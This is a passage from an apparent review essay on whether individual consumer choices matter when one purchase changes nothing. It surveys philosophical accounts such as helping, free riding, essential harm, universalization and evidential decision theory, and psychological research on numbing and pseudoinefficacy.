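On her account, an act can help if, when the person acts, it might be part of the cause of the good result, and the result might fail to happen because too few people act that way. Pouring a pint into the cart meets both conditions as long as the men might go thirsty for lack of donors. It doesn't meet the second if the machine will fill the cart anyway.

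For the shopper, the good result is less suffering on farms. If that depends on how many people stop buying chicken, and too few of them might, then leaving the chicken on the shelf could help even if it won't make a difference. The shopper therefore has a reason not to buy. The guest doesn't have the same reason, because farms won't raise fewer birds however many people turn down leftovers that are on their way to the garbage. (Refusing them might still influence the other people at the table.)

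Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021) develops a similar idea about how *secure* an outcome is. An act can bring an outcome closer to happening, or move it further from not happening, without determining whether it happens. In the Big Box example, the company stops selling the dresses if it has fewer than 10,000 customers. Each additional customer raises by one the number who would have to leave before it stopped.

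Critics doubt that helping in this sense matters. Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, agree that people have reasons to help in the everyday sense, which includes making a difference. They say that Nefsky uses the word in a special sense and still has to explain why anyone should help in that sense. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argues that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in a range of cases, and that any reasons we have to act in such situations aren't the ones she identifies.

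These objections are serious because the two conditions establish when an act is not superfluous, but not how strong the reason to do it is. A person with one pint might have to choose between adding it to the cart and giving it to a thirsty child nearby, who would certainly feel better. Giving it to the child seems clearly right. If even a small certain benefit always outweighs the reason to help without making a difference, that reason may not often outweigh the pleasure of a chicken dinner.

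### Free riding on vegans

Barrett and Raskoff argue that people who eat animal products wrong those who don't by treating them unfairly. They accept that one person's choice may do nothing, but think vegans as a group clearly reduce animal suffering, since production responds to large changes in demand. Someone who leaves that work to vegans is like a passenger who rides the subway without paying. One missing fare won't stop the trains, but the passenger still takes unfair advantage of everyone who pays.

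The comparison has an obvious gap, because the passenger gets a ride, while veganism benefits animals rather than the omnivore. Barrett and Raskoff reply that people who care about animals would pay something to reduce animal suffering, so in the economist's broad sense they do benefit when vegans reduce it. They argue that people who don't care about animals still have the obligation, because being callous doesn't release anyone from a moral obligation.

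Barrett and Raskoff also imagine a world in which every purchase affects production, so conscientious people have become vegans and factory farms are close to ruin. The farmers then add slack to their supply chains until no single purchase affects production, though large groups have as much influence as before. If only individual effects counted, the vegans would now be free to eat meat again, and the farmers would be saved. Barrett and Raskoff doubt that morality contains such a loophole.

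Budolfson argues that there is usually no successful boycott to free-ride on, but Barrett and Raskoff reply that cooperation can partly succeed. About 3% of Americans called themselves vegans in a 2018 Gallup poll, and a group that size can reduce production even if no one else joins.

Nefsky uses an example to raise a more basic difficulty. A group has to push a car up a hill, and one member, Small, is only as strong as a two-year-old. His pushing makes the job neither faster nor easier for the others. Fairness may require Small to find something useful to do, but it can't require him to push, because that takes none of the burden off anyone else. If one person's veganism is equally useless, it is hard to see how it could be that person's fair share.

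The comparison is a weaker objection than it seems, because Small is the only weak person in the group. Shoppers are more like thousands of people who are all as weak as Small and can move the car only together. Nefsky agrees that pushing would not seem pointless in that case. She takes this as a sign that each push does help in some sense, but Barrett and Raskoff could reply that fairness applies to small contributions when everyone's contribution is small.

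Barrett and Raskoff's conclusion is also less strict than the word "vegan" suggests. Someone might eat vegan food at home but accept what friends serve, if refusing is a real hardship and the exception barely reduces the group's impact. They allow that on the least demanding views of morality, a person could do their share for some other cause instead.

They are unsure about leftovers. Eating food that would otherwise be thrown away adds nothing to demand. But people who refuse it might, as a group, influence others or become less likely to buy meat themselves. If so, a guest who eats it is free riding too.

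### Harm built into the product

Budolfson thinks a purchase can be wrong because of how the product is connected to the harm done in producing it. The more essential that harm is to the product, the stronger the reason not to consume it, even if consuming it affects nobody.

Budolfson compares two skin creams. To make the first, a company painfully kills innocent people and extracts a substance from their bodies. Each victim yields enough for 100,000 bottles. The second comes from an ordinary factory, but its suppliers and the oil companies that fuel its trucks do so much wrong that the total harm per bottle is the same. If you need one of the creams and your purchase will change nothing, Budolfson expects you to think it still matters which you choose. The first cream can't be made without the killings, but better regulation could remove the harm behind the second without changing the cream.

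Budolfson measures how essential a harm is to an act by how different the world would have to be for the act to happen without it. Canned vegetables may depend on polluting fertilizer, but a change in regulations could remove most of that harm. By this measure, most everyday products are only loosely connected to the wrongs involved in making them, which answers the complaint that nearly all shopping involves complicity.

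It is harder to say whether cruelty is essential to factory-farmed chicken. Budolfson notes that people in Australia and New Zealand buy meat much as Americans do, though farmers there generally treat animals less harshly, so cruelty isn't essential to meat as such. But Budolfson also counts a company's deliberate method of production as relevant, and crowding is arguably essential to producing chicken at the supermarket's price. So the verdict depends on whether the shopper is buying "chicken" or "chicken this cheap", and it isn't obvious which description should count.

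Whichever it is, the guest is eating a bird with the same history. Budolfson's other example is soap that the Nazis made from the bodies of their victims. Using it can't support the regime now, but there are still strong reasons not to. Those reasons don't apply to a watch from an ordinary factory under the same regime. If factory-farmed chicken is similar enough to the soap, eating it is as wrong for the guest as for the shopper.

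Barrett and Raskoff object that this view makes right and wrong depend on technology in a strange way. Suppose someone invents a device that takes meat from animals painlessly and heals them at once, but no farm ever uses it. On this view, suffering is then no longer essential to meat, so eating meat from ordinary farms becomes acceptable, although the animals suffer as much as before. Budolfson accepts a similar conclusion about medical knowledge from Nazi experiments. Researchers in 1942 could not have obtained it without abusing people, but they could easily do so now, so he thinks the strong reasons not to use it have gone. His conclusion is easier to accept about experiments that ended long ago than about farms that are still running.

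They also compare bacon with chicken wings. Suppose both cause the same suffering, but a fairly small group of people can reduce it by giving up bacon, while no number of people can reduce it by giving up wings. There seems to be more reason to give up bacon, and how essential the suffering is to each product doesn't explain why.

### When someone else would do it anyway

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is considering a job in chemical weapons research. If George turns it down, someone else will take it and do the same work. Venkatesh uses George as an example of pre-emption, because the job has a large effect on the development of weapons but the expected difference George makes by taking it is zero.

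Nefsky regards this as a separate problem. In the case of the thirsty men, the question is why people should do things that would prevent harm if enough of them did. In George's case, the harm will happen whatever he does, and the question is why he should keep out of it. She allows that complicity or integrity might answer the second question without answering the first. Accounts based on them may therefore work well for this narrower purpose.

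Venkatesh connects pre-emption with Iris Marion Young's work on *structural injustice*, in which people suffer serious wrongs because of how a whole system operates. The standard example is the clothing industry, where competition keeps any one firm from improving working conditions. Young did not want to blame people for acts that make no difference, but still thought they had obligations to change the system. Venkatesh is sympathetic to act consequentialism, and suspects that it needs a similarly political and collective answer to pre-emption.

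This seems right about the factories, where a law that binds every firm can achieve what no single firm can. But it only gives the shopper a reason to organize or campaign, and someone who does as much of that as anyone could ask can still wonder whether to buy the chicken.

### The shopper and the guest compared

Few of these philosophers discuss leftovers, so most of the verdicts below on the guest extend their principles to a new case. All the verdicts rest on the assumption that neither act affects production.

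| Account | Buying the chicken | Eating the leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| Causal complicity (Katz) | Slightly complicit, and wrong if easy to avoid | Not complicit |
| Sets of acts (Parfit) | Wrong if the purchase belongs to the harmful set | Not wrong, since such acts do no harm together |
| Shared intention (Kutz) | Not participation in the harm | Not participation in the harm |
| Adding to the cause (Wieland and van Oeveren) | Some reason not to | No reason not to |
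| Helping (Nefsky) | Some reason not to, if abstaining could help | No reason not to, unless refusing could influence others |
| Free riding (Barrett and Raskoff) | Usually wrong | Unclear |
| Essential harm (Budolfson) | Wrong if cruelty is essential enough to the product | The same as buying |
| Structural injustice (Young, Venkatesh) | No clear verdict, but a duty to help change the system | No clear verdict, but the same duty |

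Most accounts that imply the shopper acts wrongly either excuse the guest or give no firm verdict. The reason is nearly always that enough purchases together keep farms in business, while eating leftovers doesn't. These accounts set aside the effects of a single act, but they still distinguish the shopper from the guest by what acts of each kind can do together. This supports Nefsky's suspicion that many of them reflect a concern with influencing the outcome. Budolfson's account is the clearest exception, and the one that judges the guest as harshly as the shopper.

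### Good but not required

Several of these accounts give a reason not to buy the chicken without showing that buying it is wrong. In *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, Schwarz (2025) proposes accepting this result. Under "new ethical veganism", being vegan is morally good but not necessarily obligatory. Schwarz suggests that replies to the inefficacy argument may support this position better than they support a strict duty.

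Being vegan might be *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, like giving a stranger a kidney. It might express a virtue such as compassion, or be one way of fulfilling an imperfect duty, which leaves people some choice about when and how to act on it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds a related view, that buying meat is a moral mistake but a permissible one.

This lowers the standard that an account has to meet. The tiny contribution Katz describes matters too little to make most purchases wrong, but it could still make refusing them a little better. The guest has less to worry about, because most of the accounts give no reason to refuse the leftovers.

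But someone who defends the weaker position still has to say what is good about abstaining. Nefsky points out that giving away water that can't help anyone looks wasteful rather than generous, and the same could be true of giving up a chicken dinner when no chicken benefits. A new ethical vegan therefore needs to show either that abstaining could help or that it is good to stay out of a wrong one can't prevent.

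## Does it matter what would happen if everyone did the same?

"What if everyone did that?" is a common answer to people who think one purchase makes no difference. It can express three different claims.

Someone who asks "what if everyone did the same?" and leaves a chicken on the shelf may be applying a moral test: it would be bad if everyone bought factory-farmed chicken, so nobody should, whatever other people actually do. They may be treating their own choice as evidence that many of the thousands of shoppers who resemble them will probably decide against chicken today too. Or they may hope to influence friends, who might order lentils after seeing them do it.

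Influence is part of what a choice causes, so anyone who appeals to influence is denying that the choice changes nothing. But the test and the evidence could each give even a shopper who accepts that the purchase changes nothing a reason not to buy, because both allow the suffering of chickens to count against buying even if buying doesn't add to it.

### Everyone doing it, and everyone feeling free to

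*Universalization* means judging an act by what would happen if everyone in a similar position did, or felt free to do, the same. Immanuel Kant made a version of it central to his ethics in 1785, arguing that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

Taken literally, the test has the absurd result that becoming a dentist is wrong, because society would collapse if everyone did it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people instead ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the same. Most people don't want to be dentists, so that freedom is harmless. The test then depends on how many people would act if they thought it permissible.

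Their main example is John, one of 20 vacationers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish population collapses by the end of the summer. John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he can use it without harming anyone. Whether he passes the test depends on how many of the others want to use it.

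The answer also depends on how one describes what John does. If he uses the hook on July 17, his principle could be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on July 17. The last two seem contrived. But "use the hook whenever you know that nobody else will" fits John's situation exactly, and if everyone followed it, the fish would be safe. Parfit made a similar point about useless contributions.

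This way out works less well for chicken. Suppose everyone in a town follows the principle "buy a chicken only if your purchase won't change the butcher's order". If the butcher orders in crates of 25 and 67 people want a chicken one day, all 67 can buy one under this principle. No single purchase changes the order, but the butcher still orders two crates. So adding "when it makes no difference" to the principle doesn't guarantee a harmless result.

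### What people think of John

Levine and colleagues used the hook to test whether people reason this way. They compared universalization with four other questions people might ask, each of which would lead to a different pattern of judgments as more of the vacationers become interested in the hook.

| Question a person might ask | Predicted judgment of John as interest grows |
|---|---|
| Does this one act do harm? | Acceptable throughout |
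| Is there a rule against it? | The same answer throughout |
| If the others give in, could John's hook be the one that tips the balance? | Worst when the number interested is in the range where fish start to die, better again above it |
| How many others seem to think it's wrong? | Steadily worse, wherever the danger begins |
| What if everyone felt free to do it? | A sharp drop where fish would start to die |

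In their formula for universalization, the probability that someone finds the act acceptable is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here U(0) is how well things go if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people use it. τ measures how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning toward one answer.

In one experiment, none of the other 19 vacationers wanted the hook, and 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. In another version, all 19 wanted it but had decided not to use it because they worried about the fish. Only 44% found John's use acceptable in that version, although he still knew that nobody else would use the hook. The results cover about 600 people, after Levine and colleagues excluded nearly 400 who failed the control questions. The versions about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams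 gave similar results.

The difference counts against the first two questions in the table, and also against the third, which resembles the reasoning about pivotal purchases. If participants had worried that the others would give in, they should have thought the fish were doomed with or without John's hook, and so seen his using it as harmless.

The fourth question is harder to exclude, because 19 people who refrain from something they want to do may look like people who think it's wrong. So in a second experiment, with 250 participants, the others always refrained out of a personal commitment to traditional fishing. 51% thought John could use the hook when heavy use would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when no amount of use would harm them. The others behaved the same way in both versions, so participants were responding to what would happen if everyone used the hook.

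Another experiment tested whether people consider losses to others as well as to the person acting. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits. If all the fishermen used it too, the fish would die, but John's business would not suffer. Some Kantians object mainly to acts that would defeat their own purpose if everyone did them, and John's use of the oil would not, since he would still profit. Even so, 71% of participants approved of his using it when the fishermen had no interest in the oil, but only 42% approved when all the fishermen were interested. Participants were apparently thinking about everyone's welfare.

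People differed widely around these averages. Levine and colleagues asked 350 participants whether John's act was acceptable for six different numbers of interested vacationers. 55% of participants always found it acceptable and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answer depending on the number, and their approval fell mostly at the point where the fish would start to die.

Fairness might explain some of the results. John is taking advantage of other people's restraint if 19 of them give up something they want and the fish survive as a result, but not if nobody else wants the hook or no amount of use can hurt the fish. Levine and colleagues did not include a fairness model among the rivals they tested, but they did ask which explanations of the wrong were convincing. Of the answers, 86% endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" and 56% endorsed unfairness.

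They also told simpler stories to 191 children aged 4 to 11 on Boston Common. Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a stone path that children use to walk home. In one story, nobody else wants a rock. In the other, all the children do, but they leave the rocks alone to keep the path. Children were more likely to say that taking a rock was okay when only Jimmy wanted one, and the difference did not clearly depend on age. But of the 180 children who answered both kinds of story, 143 gave the same answer each time. Twenty-six accepted taking a rock only when nobody else wanted one, and 11 accepted it only when the others did. The effect is modest, but it is surprising if, as the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought, people rarely reason this way without training in moral theory.

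Participants in the hook study read exactly how many users the lake could support, but in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had people work out the consequences themselves. Participants watched 39 videos in which eight characters lined up for water and one left the line to head straight for the water. One group of 49 rated how acceptable this was. Another group of 50 estimated how things would go if everyone felt free to do it, and their estimates closely matched a computer simulation of all eight leaving the line (correlation of 0.84).

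The moral ratings depended both on what the line-jumper actually caused and on what would happen if everyone did the same (universalization). In one video, a character sneaks into a narrow path and total waiting time falls, but participants still disapproved, apparently because the path would jam if everyone tried it. Universalization helped predict the ratings of 64% of individual participants, and actual effects on total welfare helped for 51%. The best model used total welfare to measure what would happen if everyone jumped the line, but one that counted only the delays people would suffer did almost as well.

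It is hard to say how a person imagines eight people who are all trying to anticipate one another. *How do People Universalize?* compares possible answers, from quick rules of thumb to exhaustive planning, with people's judgments. It also varies how far each imagined person thinks ahead about the others.

None of this shows that people who disapprove of John are right. The lake example is also unusually clear-cut, because John knows for certain that he is below the threshold. Shoppers rarely know this, so someone who asks what would happen if everyone bought chicken will often reach the same verdict as someone who calculates the expected effects of buying it.

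### A consumer who is partly Kantian

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe people who give the test partial weight. Their *homo moralis* judges a rule for buying by how well off she herself would be if each other person followed the same rule with probability κ (the Greek letter kappa), which is her *degree of morality*. At κ = 0 she is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 she is a complete Kantian. She weighs her options as if others might copy her, without believing that a share κ of them will.

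Fosgerau and Weibull apply the idea to goods that harm the environment. Suppose a purchase does z dollars of damage, which falls equally on n people. Each person, including the buyer, loses z/n. A selfish buyer counts only that. A *homo moralis* also imagines each of the other n − 1 people making a matching purchase with probability κ, which would cost her, in total,

z/n + κ × (n − 1) × z/n

In a large population this is almost exactly κ × z. Without a tax, she therefore buys only if her surplus (what the good is worth to her minus its price) exceeds κ × z.

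The long flight from earlier does $370 of climate damage. If the ticket costs $500 and the trip is worth $600 to the traveler, the surplus is $100. A traveler with κ = 0.13 counts $48 of the damage and flies, while one with κ = 0.5 counts $185 and stays home. The threshold is κ = 100 ÷ 370, or about 0.27. Fosgerau and Weibull cite laboratory estimates in which the average κ is 0.13 and the highest is 0.8, so most people would probably take this flight.

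The model explains how someone could hold back from buying without expecting to change anything. But its thought experiment is oddly self-centered, because the buyer considers only what she would lose. Fosgerau and Weibull acknowledge that harm to animals or future people counts only to the extent that it distresses consumers. A complete Kantian of this kind who felt nothing for chickens would have no reason to avoid buying one. The model also fits the tour-boat experiment poorly, because John would lose nothing if everybody used the oil, yet many participants still objected. One could repair this by having John choose a rule before he knows whether he will own a tour boat or a fishing boat.

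### What a tax does to a moral consumer

Fosgerau and Weibull find that the effect of consumers' morality on the environmental tax needed depends on whether those consumers know where the revenue goes. Moral consumers already hold back, which could make a lower tax sufficient. In the model, the government returns all the revenue to the population in equal shares.

Suppose it taxes the flight at its full damage of $370. A traveler who knows about the refunds imagines other people flying too, and sees that the refunds she would get exactly balance the damage they would do her, so the term that κ multiplies is zero. She compares the value of the trip with the new price of $870, just as a selfish traveler would, and if the trip is worth $600, both stay at home. If everyone has the same κ, the full tax is best for any value of κ short of complete Kantianism.

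If travelers don't know about the refunds, they count the damage on top of the tax. With κ = 0.13 for everyone, the best tax is (1 − 0.13) × $370, or about $322. A traveler adds $48 for conscience and again flies only if the trip is worth more than $870. This case is realistic, since surveys in Canada and Switzerland found that many residents didn't know they were getting carbon-tax rebates. When only some travelers know about the refunds, the best tax is between those for the two cases, but the travelers who know fly too much and the others fly too little.

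Under a cap on emissions, consumers who don't know about the cap react to the price of allowances as they would to a tax. Those who do know about it and ask "what if everyone did that?" may find that emissions would stay at the cap even if others also bought less. Fosgerau and Weibull show that if the cap is at least as strict as the emissions level that a full tax would produce, there is an equilibrium in which everyone with κ below 1 behaves as if they were selfish. With a looser cap, this equilibrium may not exist, because a very moral consumer may prefer a rule that would bring emissions below the cap if others followed it.

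### Two prisoners who think alike

A *homo moralis* only imagines other people acting as she does, while someone who treats her own choice as evidence about theirs expects them to actually do so. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such evidence should affect what a person does.

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what would happen if the person did each one. *Evidential decision theory* ranks them by what the person should expect, given that they do each one. The two usually agree, but *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (Fullhart, 2024) shows how they differ in a dilemma adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. Two prisoners in separate cells can each stay silent or inform on the other. Each cares only about their own money.

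| | The other stays silent | The other informs |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | You get $1,000,000, the other gets $1,000,000 | You get $0, the other gets $1,001,000 |
| **You inform** | You get $1,001,000, the other gets $0 | You get $1,000, the other gets $1,000 |

Informing pays you $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does. Your choice can't affect the other prisoner's, so causal decision theory recommends informing.

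But suppose the two of you tend to think alike, so that there is a probability c that you make the same choice. By evidential decision theory, the two options are worth

- silence: 1,000,000 × c
- informing: 1,000 × c + 1,001,000 × (1 − c)

Staying silent has the higher expected payoff when c is above 0.5005. This threshold is so low because mutual silence pays each prisoner a thousand times the extra $1,000 gained by informing. If mutual silence paid each prisoner only $2,000, and informing on a silent partner paid $3,000, c would have to be above 0.75.

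Two prisoners who follow evidential decision theory will usually get a million dollars each, while two who follow causal decision theory will usually get $1,000 each. Evidentialists take this as a sign that their theory is better. Causal theorists reply that anyone who informs is $1,000 richer than they would otherwise have been, and that those who got only $1,000 were just unlucky to have a partner who also informed.

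The prisoners' problem arises partly because they are selfish. If each cared equally about both, causal decision theory would also recommend silence, since staying silent leaves the two better off in total whatever the other does. For impartial people, the argument matters mainly when small contributions have no effect until there are enough of them.

### Voting and shopping as evidence

Fullhart's main example is a voter who supports Daisy over Donald in a state where Daisy is almost certain to win. One more vote there will not change who becomes president. But the voter may resemble people in closely fought states, whose turnout could change the result. If so, Daisy is more likely to win given that the voter turns out than given that the voter stays home, and evidential decision theory may recommend voting.

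The same reasoning could apply to Richard's T-shirts, where sales are thousands of shirts away from the threshold. One customer who gives up the shirts can't bring sales to the threshold alone, but if the decision is evidence that thousands of others are giving them up too, it may also be evidence that Richard will print less.

Fullhart notes that Chignell had already argued that people's acts are correlated in some of these cases, and that this could justify certain sacrifices on evidential grounds. But Chignell mainly asks how people who think they have good reasons not to buy factory-farmed meat can keep up their resolve. He argues that they may be justified in having faith in several propositions that would help, including that evidential decision theory is true.

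How much you can learn about similar people from your own choice depends on what you already know. Suppose a million voters are like you, and you think it equally likely that 50% or 60% of them will vote. If you vote, the higher figure becomes a little more likely, and you should expect about 10,000 more votes from the group than if you had stayed home. If good polls had already narrowed the possibilities to 54.9% and 55.1%, the difference would be about four votes.

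Fullhart answers that polls leave plenty of uncertainty in close states, and that more information can also reveal correlations, for instance if you find that you voted for the winner in every past election. Psychologists have found that people estimate how common a response is more accurately after saying how they would respond themselves, so their own choices do seem to give them information about other people's.

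Fullhart's evidence for correlated voting is mostly that members of the same demographic group vote alike. But you already know your own age, education and party. The argument works only if you can learn something about other voters from your final decision that you couldn't learn from these facts. Your reason for voting also matters. If you vote because you find evidential decision theory convincing, your vote is evidence mainly about other people who find it convincing, and few voters have heard of it. A shopper who gives up chicken after watching a popular documentary may learn more from that decision about what others will do.

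Another objection is that whatever brings out Daisy's supporters may also bring out Donald's. Fullhart thinks the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but the evidence could be weak even if they cancel only partly. If the opposing effect were larger, a vote for Daisy would be evidence against her winning. Fullhart even accepts that an undecided voter who has always picked the loser may have to vote for Donald, because that is the best sign that Daisy will win.

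Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory. The voter would be trying to receive good news instead of trying to bring about a good result. Fullhart finds the implication unsurprising and notes that it can apply to only a few people, since most people's choices can't be the opposite of most other people's.

Someone who can't decide between the two theories might hedge. *The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that an altruist should often follow evidential decision theory even while thinking causal decision theory considerably more likely to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving up a chicken directly spares 0.76 of a bird and is also a sign that 1,000 similar people will do the same, which would spare another 760. If there is a 10% chance that such evidence matters, it adds 76 birds to the calculation, 100 times the direct effect. The calculation requires a common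 scale for what is at stake under each theory. Its result also depends mostly on the number of similar people, which is the part shoppers know least about.

### Do green choices spread?

Influence raises no such puzzle, because changing someone else's behavior is an ordinary effect. If each person who gives up chicken leads, on average, r others to do so who otherwise wouldn't have, and each of them has the same influence, then each person who starts accounts for 1 + r + r² + … people, including themselves. This equals 1 ÷ (1 − r) when r is below 1. If r were 0.2, giving up one chicken would spare 0.95 of a bird in total, instead of 0.76.

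No one seems to have a good estimate of r for diets. *When Small Acts Scale* (Makrehchi 2025) models r as the product of how many people see an act, how much of its force survives each step, and how likely each person is to pass it on. In an example about endorsing vaccination, one set of values gives r = 0.6 and a total effect 2.5 times the direct one. With higher values for the second and third factors, r rises to 2.1 and the total after six steps is 77 times the direct effect. Makrehchi chose these values for illustration, so the example shows how sensitive the total is to them but doesn't estimate its actual size. The model also treats everyone's contacts as new people, but in real life friends share friends, so such a cascade soon runs out of people to convert.

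Some experiments suggest that behavior spreads. Makrehchi cites randomized experiments by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis in which people played games with shared money, and cooperation remained detectable up to three steps away from the person who started it. In field experiments, hotel guests reused their towels more often when they learned that other guests did. But the guests were told what many others did, so these experiments don't show how much one guest matters. A larger audience can also weaken the effect. In studies of emergencies, each bystander was sometimes less likely to help when more were present.

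Solar panels are a more promising case, because they are expensive and visible from the street. *Understanding the householder solar panel consumer* (Leocata, Livieri and colleagues, 2026) models Italian households that learn about solar power, plan to buy panels, and then install them. How quickly they do so depends on how many others already have panels and how soon the panels pay for themselves. The model reproduces the growth in household installations between 2006 and 2020.

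That fit doesn't show how many neighbors one household persuades, because Leocata and colleagues built imitation into the model and subsidies were changing during the same years. Even when panels appear one after another on a street, imitation may not be the reason. Neighbors often have similar roofs and incomes, and the same installer may have knocked on every door. The first household's panels would then be a sign that others will follow, but not the cause. To measure influence, researchers would have to change what some households do, then compare their neighbors with the neighbors of similar households left alone.

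The influence of food choices also depends on who finds out about them. Friends may notice a vegetarian dish at a dinner party, but nobody notices when a shopper doesn't buy a chicken. This could give people more reason to avoid meat in company than alone. It also brings back the disconnect problem, because someone who praised lentils in public and ate chicken in private might persuade just as many friends, as long as they didn't find out.

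## Why does a small contribution feel like nothing?

Someone can accept that giving up a chicken spares about three-quarters of a bird and still feel it does nothing, because Americans eat more than 9 billion chickens a year. Psychologists have offered several explanations for this feeling. Most of their experiments are about rescuing people, and some of the best-known findings have failed in later tests.

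### The same lives in a bigger camp

In the summer of 1994, when more than a million refugees had fled from Rwanda to Zaire, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine they were officials choosing between aid programs (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1996). One program would bring clean water to a camp of 250,000 refugees and another to a camp of 11,000. Each would save 4,500 lives. The students compared each water program with plans to fix roads or create jobs at home, never with the other water program. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favored the refugees, the program for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20.

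That gap is small, but 44% of the students said outright that it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, just after nearly all of them had agreed that the number saved was the same. Only 14% preferred the larger camp.

In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Excluding students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp, they chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. They marked down the large camps just as much when other donors were already meeting 93% of the need, which suggests that the preference didn't come from worry about riots over scarce water. That worry could justify avoiding a crowded camp, as could the risk of disease spreading there again.

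Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this *psychophysical numbing*. A candle brightens a dark room noticeably and a sunny one hardly at all, and they think that people respond to lives in a similar way. Psychologists often describe such responses with the formula

perceived size = k × (actual size)^β

where k is a constant and β is below 1. A study of how people perceive the death tolls of wars put β at 0.32, so a war that kills nine times as many people seems only about twice as big. If everyone in the two camps were in danger, the same β would make saving 4,500 lives feel about ten times as valuable in the small camp. The students' preferences were much milder than that. The wording also matters: when people in the war study read about deaths per day instead of deaths per war, β rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared.

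In a third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher minimum for deadlier diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. But when the students ranked three treatments side by side, more than 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved, and 16% by the proportion saved.

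*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten much larger studies with 9,187 participants in total. Two were about proportions. In the first of these, people rated medical projects of equal cost from 0 to 100, or chose between them.

| How people judged | 6 of 6 patients against 6 of 100 | 4 of 4 patients against 6 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, one project per person | 79 against 44 | 73 against 44 |
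| Rating, both side by side | 80 against 57 | 80 against 63 |
| Share choosing the project that saves everyone | 84% | 46% |

The finding that people judge a project by the proportion of lives it saves has held up well, but the effect weakens when people must choose between projects and the one that saves a higher proportion saves fewer lives. Shoppers are usually like people who see one project at a time. They know that farms hold a huge number of chickens, and nothing at the checkout shows them how much one bird would matter on its own.

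### Flocks and individuals

Proportions may matter more when people picture those at risk as a single group. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, asked 30 students to choose between programs such as one that saves 14 of 17 people and one that saves 15 of 175. Figures representing the people either came onto the screen separately or marched in together, but the final pictures were identical. On a scale from 0 (a strong preference for saving more lives) to 1 (a strong preference for saving a higher proportion), students averaged 0.34 when the figures came in separately and 0.56 when they marched in together.

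Another 50 students judged which choice was morally obligatory, and the result was similar. Both samples are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the explanation is right, it could matter for farm animals, because people may find it easier to picture a flock than 20,000 separate chickens. Bartels and Burnett suggest that people think of animals as a group more than they do humans, although in these two experiments the animation had about the same effect for both.

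In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (2013), Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues told 181 students that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of some wood storks, and that local groups wanted to rebuild 450 platforms. Students who didn't consider themselves environmentalists said they would give an average of $14.46 if the population was 1,100 storks, but $9.49 if it was 25,000. Environmentalists said they would give $18.08 for the smaller population and $19.00 for the larger one.

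This could mean that caring about a problem protects people from drop-in-the-bucket thinking. But the study included only 57 environmentalists, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant for volunteering but not for donations. Bartels and Burnett, by contrast, found that the animation most affected the students with the strongest moral convictions about a topic. It shifted them toward numbers when the figures moved separately and toward proportions when the figures marched.

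### The children out of reach

Someone who can save one child may also know of others who will get no help. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, argue that this knowledge dampens the *warm glow*, the good feeling people expect from helping. They call the resulting false sense that help is pointless *pseudoinefficacy*.

Researchers gave 94 Swedish students seven 10-kronor coins each and invited them to donate any of the money to Save the Children. Some students read about one child facing hunger, either Rokia or Moussa, and offered an average of 26.5 kronor. Others read about both children, learned that their money would go to one of them, and offered an average of 20.2 kronor.

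The second group didn't know which child would benefit, and people may dislike that uncertainty. So in later experiments, Västfjäll and colleagues named the child. They asked 543 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, the warm glow they would expect from helping one child. The average was 54.9 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 when the child appeared with one other they couldn't help, and 47.1 with six others they couldn't help.

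Västfjäll and colleagues call this response non-rational because the donation does just as much for the child whether or not others are out of reach. They adapt Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Seeing a second child drowning too far away to save gives you no reason to leave the first one in the water. You can feel sad about the second child without making a mistake, but it is a mistake to let that sadness count against rescuing the first. This criticism applies best to people who donate for the child's sake, since someone who donates to feel good does get less for their money when the feeling is weaker.

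A small contribution may feel like nothing because people average their feelings instead of adding them. In a shopping experiment, each group saw only one of two dinnerware sets. People would pay more for a small set in good condition than for a larger set that included all the same pieces, some extra good ones and some broken ones. The broken pieces seem to have lowered the average.

Simple averaging doesn't fit all the evidence about children. If people simply averaged their feelings, anything neutral placed beside the child should also lower the warm glow, but six abstract shapes did not lower it in an experiment with 148 students. Six unpleasant pictures, including one of a shark, did lower it in another experiment with 104. So bad feelings seem to spill over even when they have nothing to do with the child. But people expected about the same glow from helping two children (55.8) as from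 helping one (54.9), which fits averaging better than adding.

Several of these differences only just reach statistical significance, and one group in the experiment with unpleasant pictures had 26 people. Västfjäll and colleagues asked about donations only in the first experiment, and there the students who read about both children weren't clearly less likely to think their money would make a difference. The evidence that people lose some good feeling is therefore better than the evidence that they believe helping is useless.

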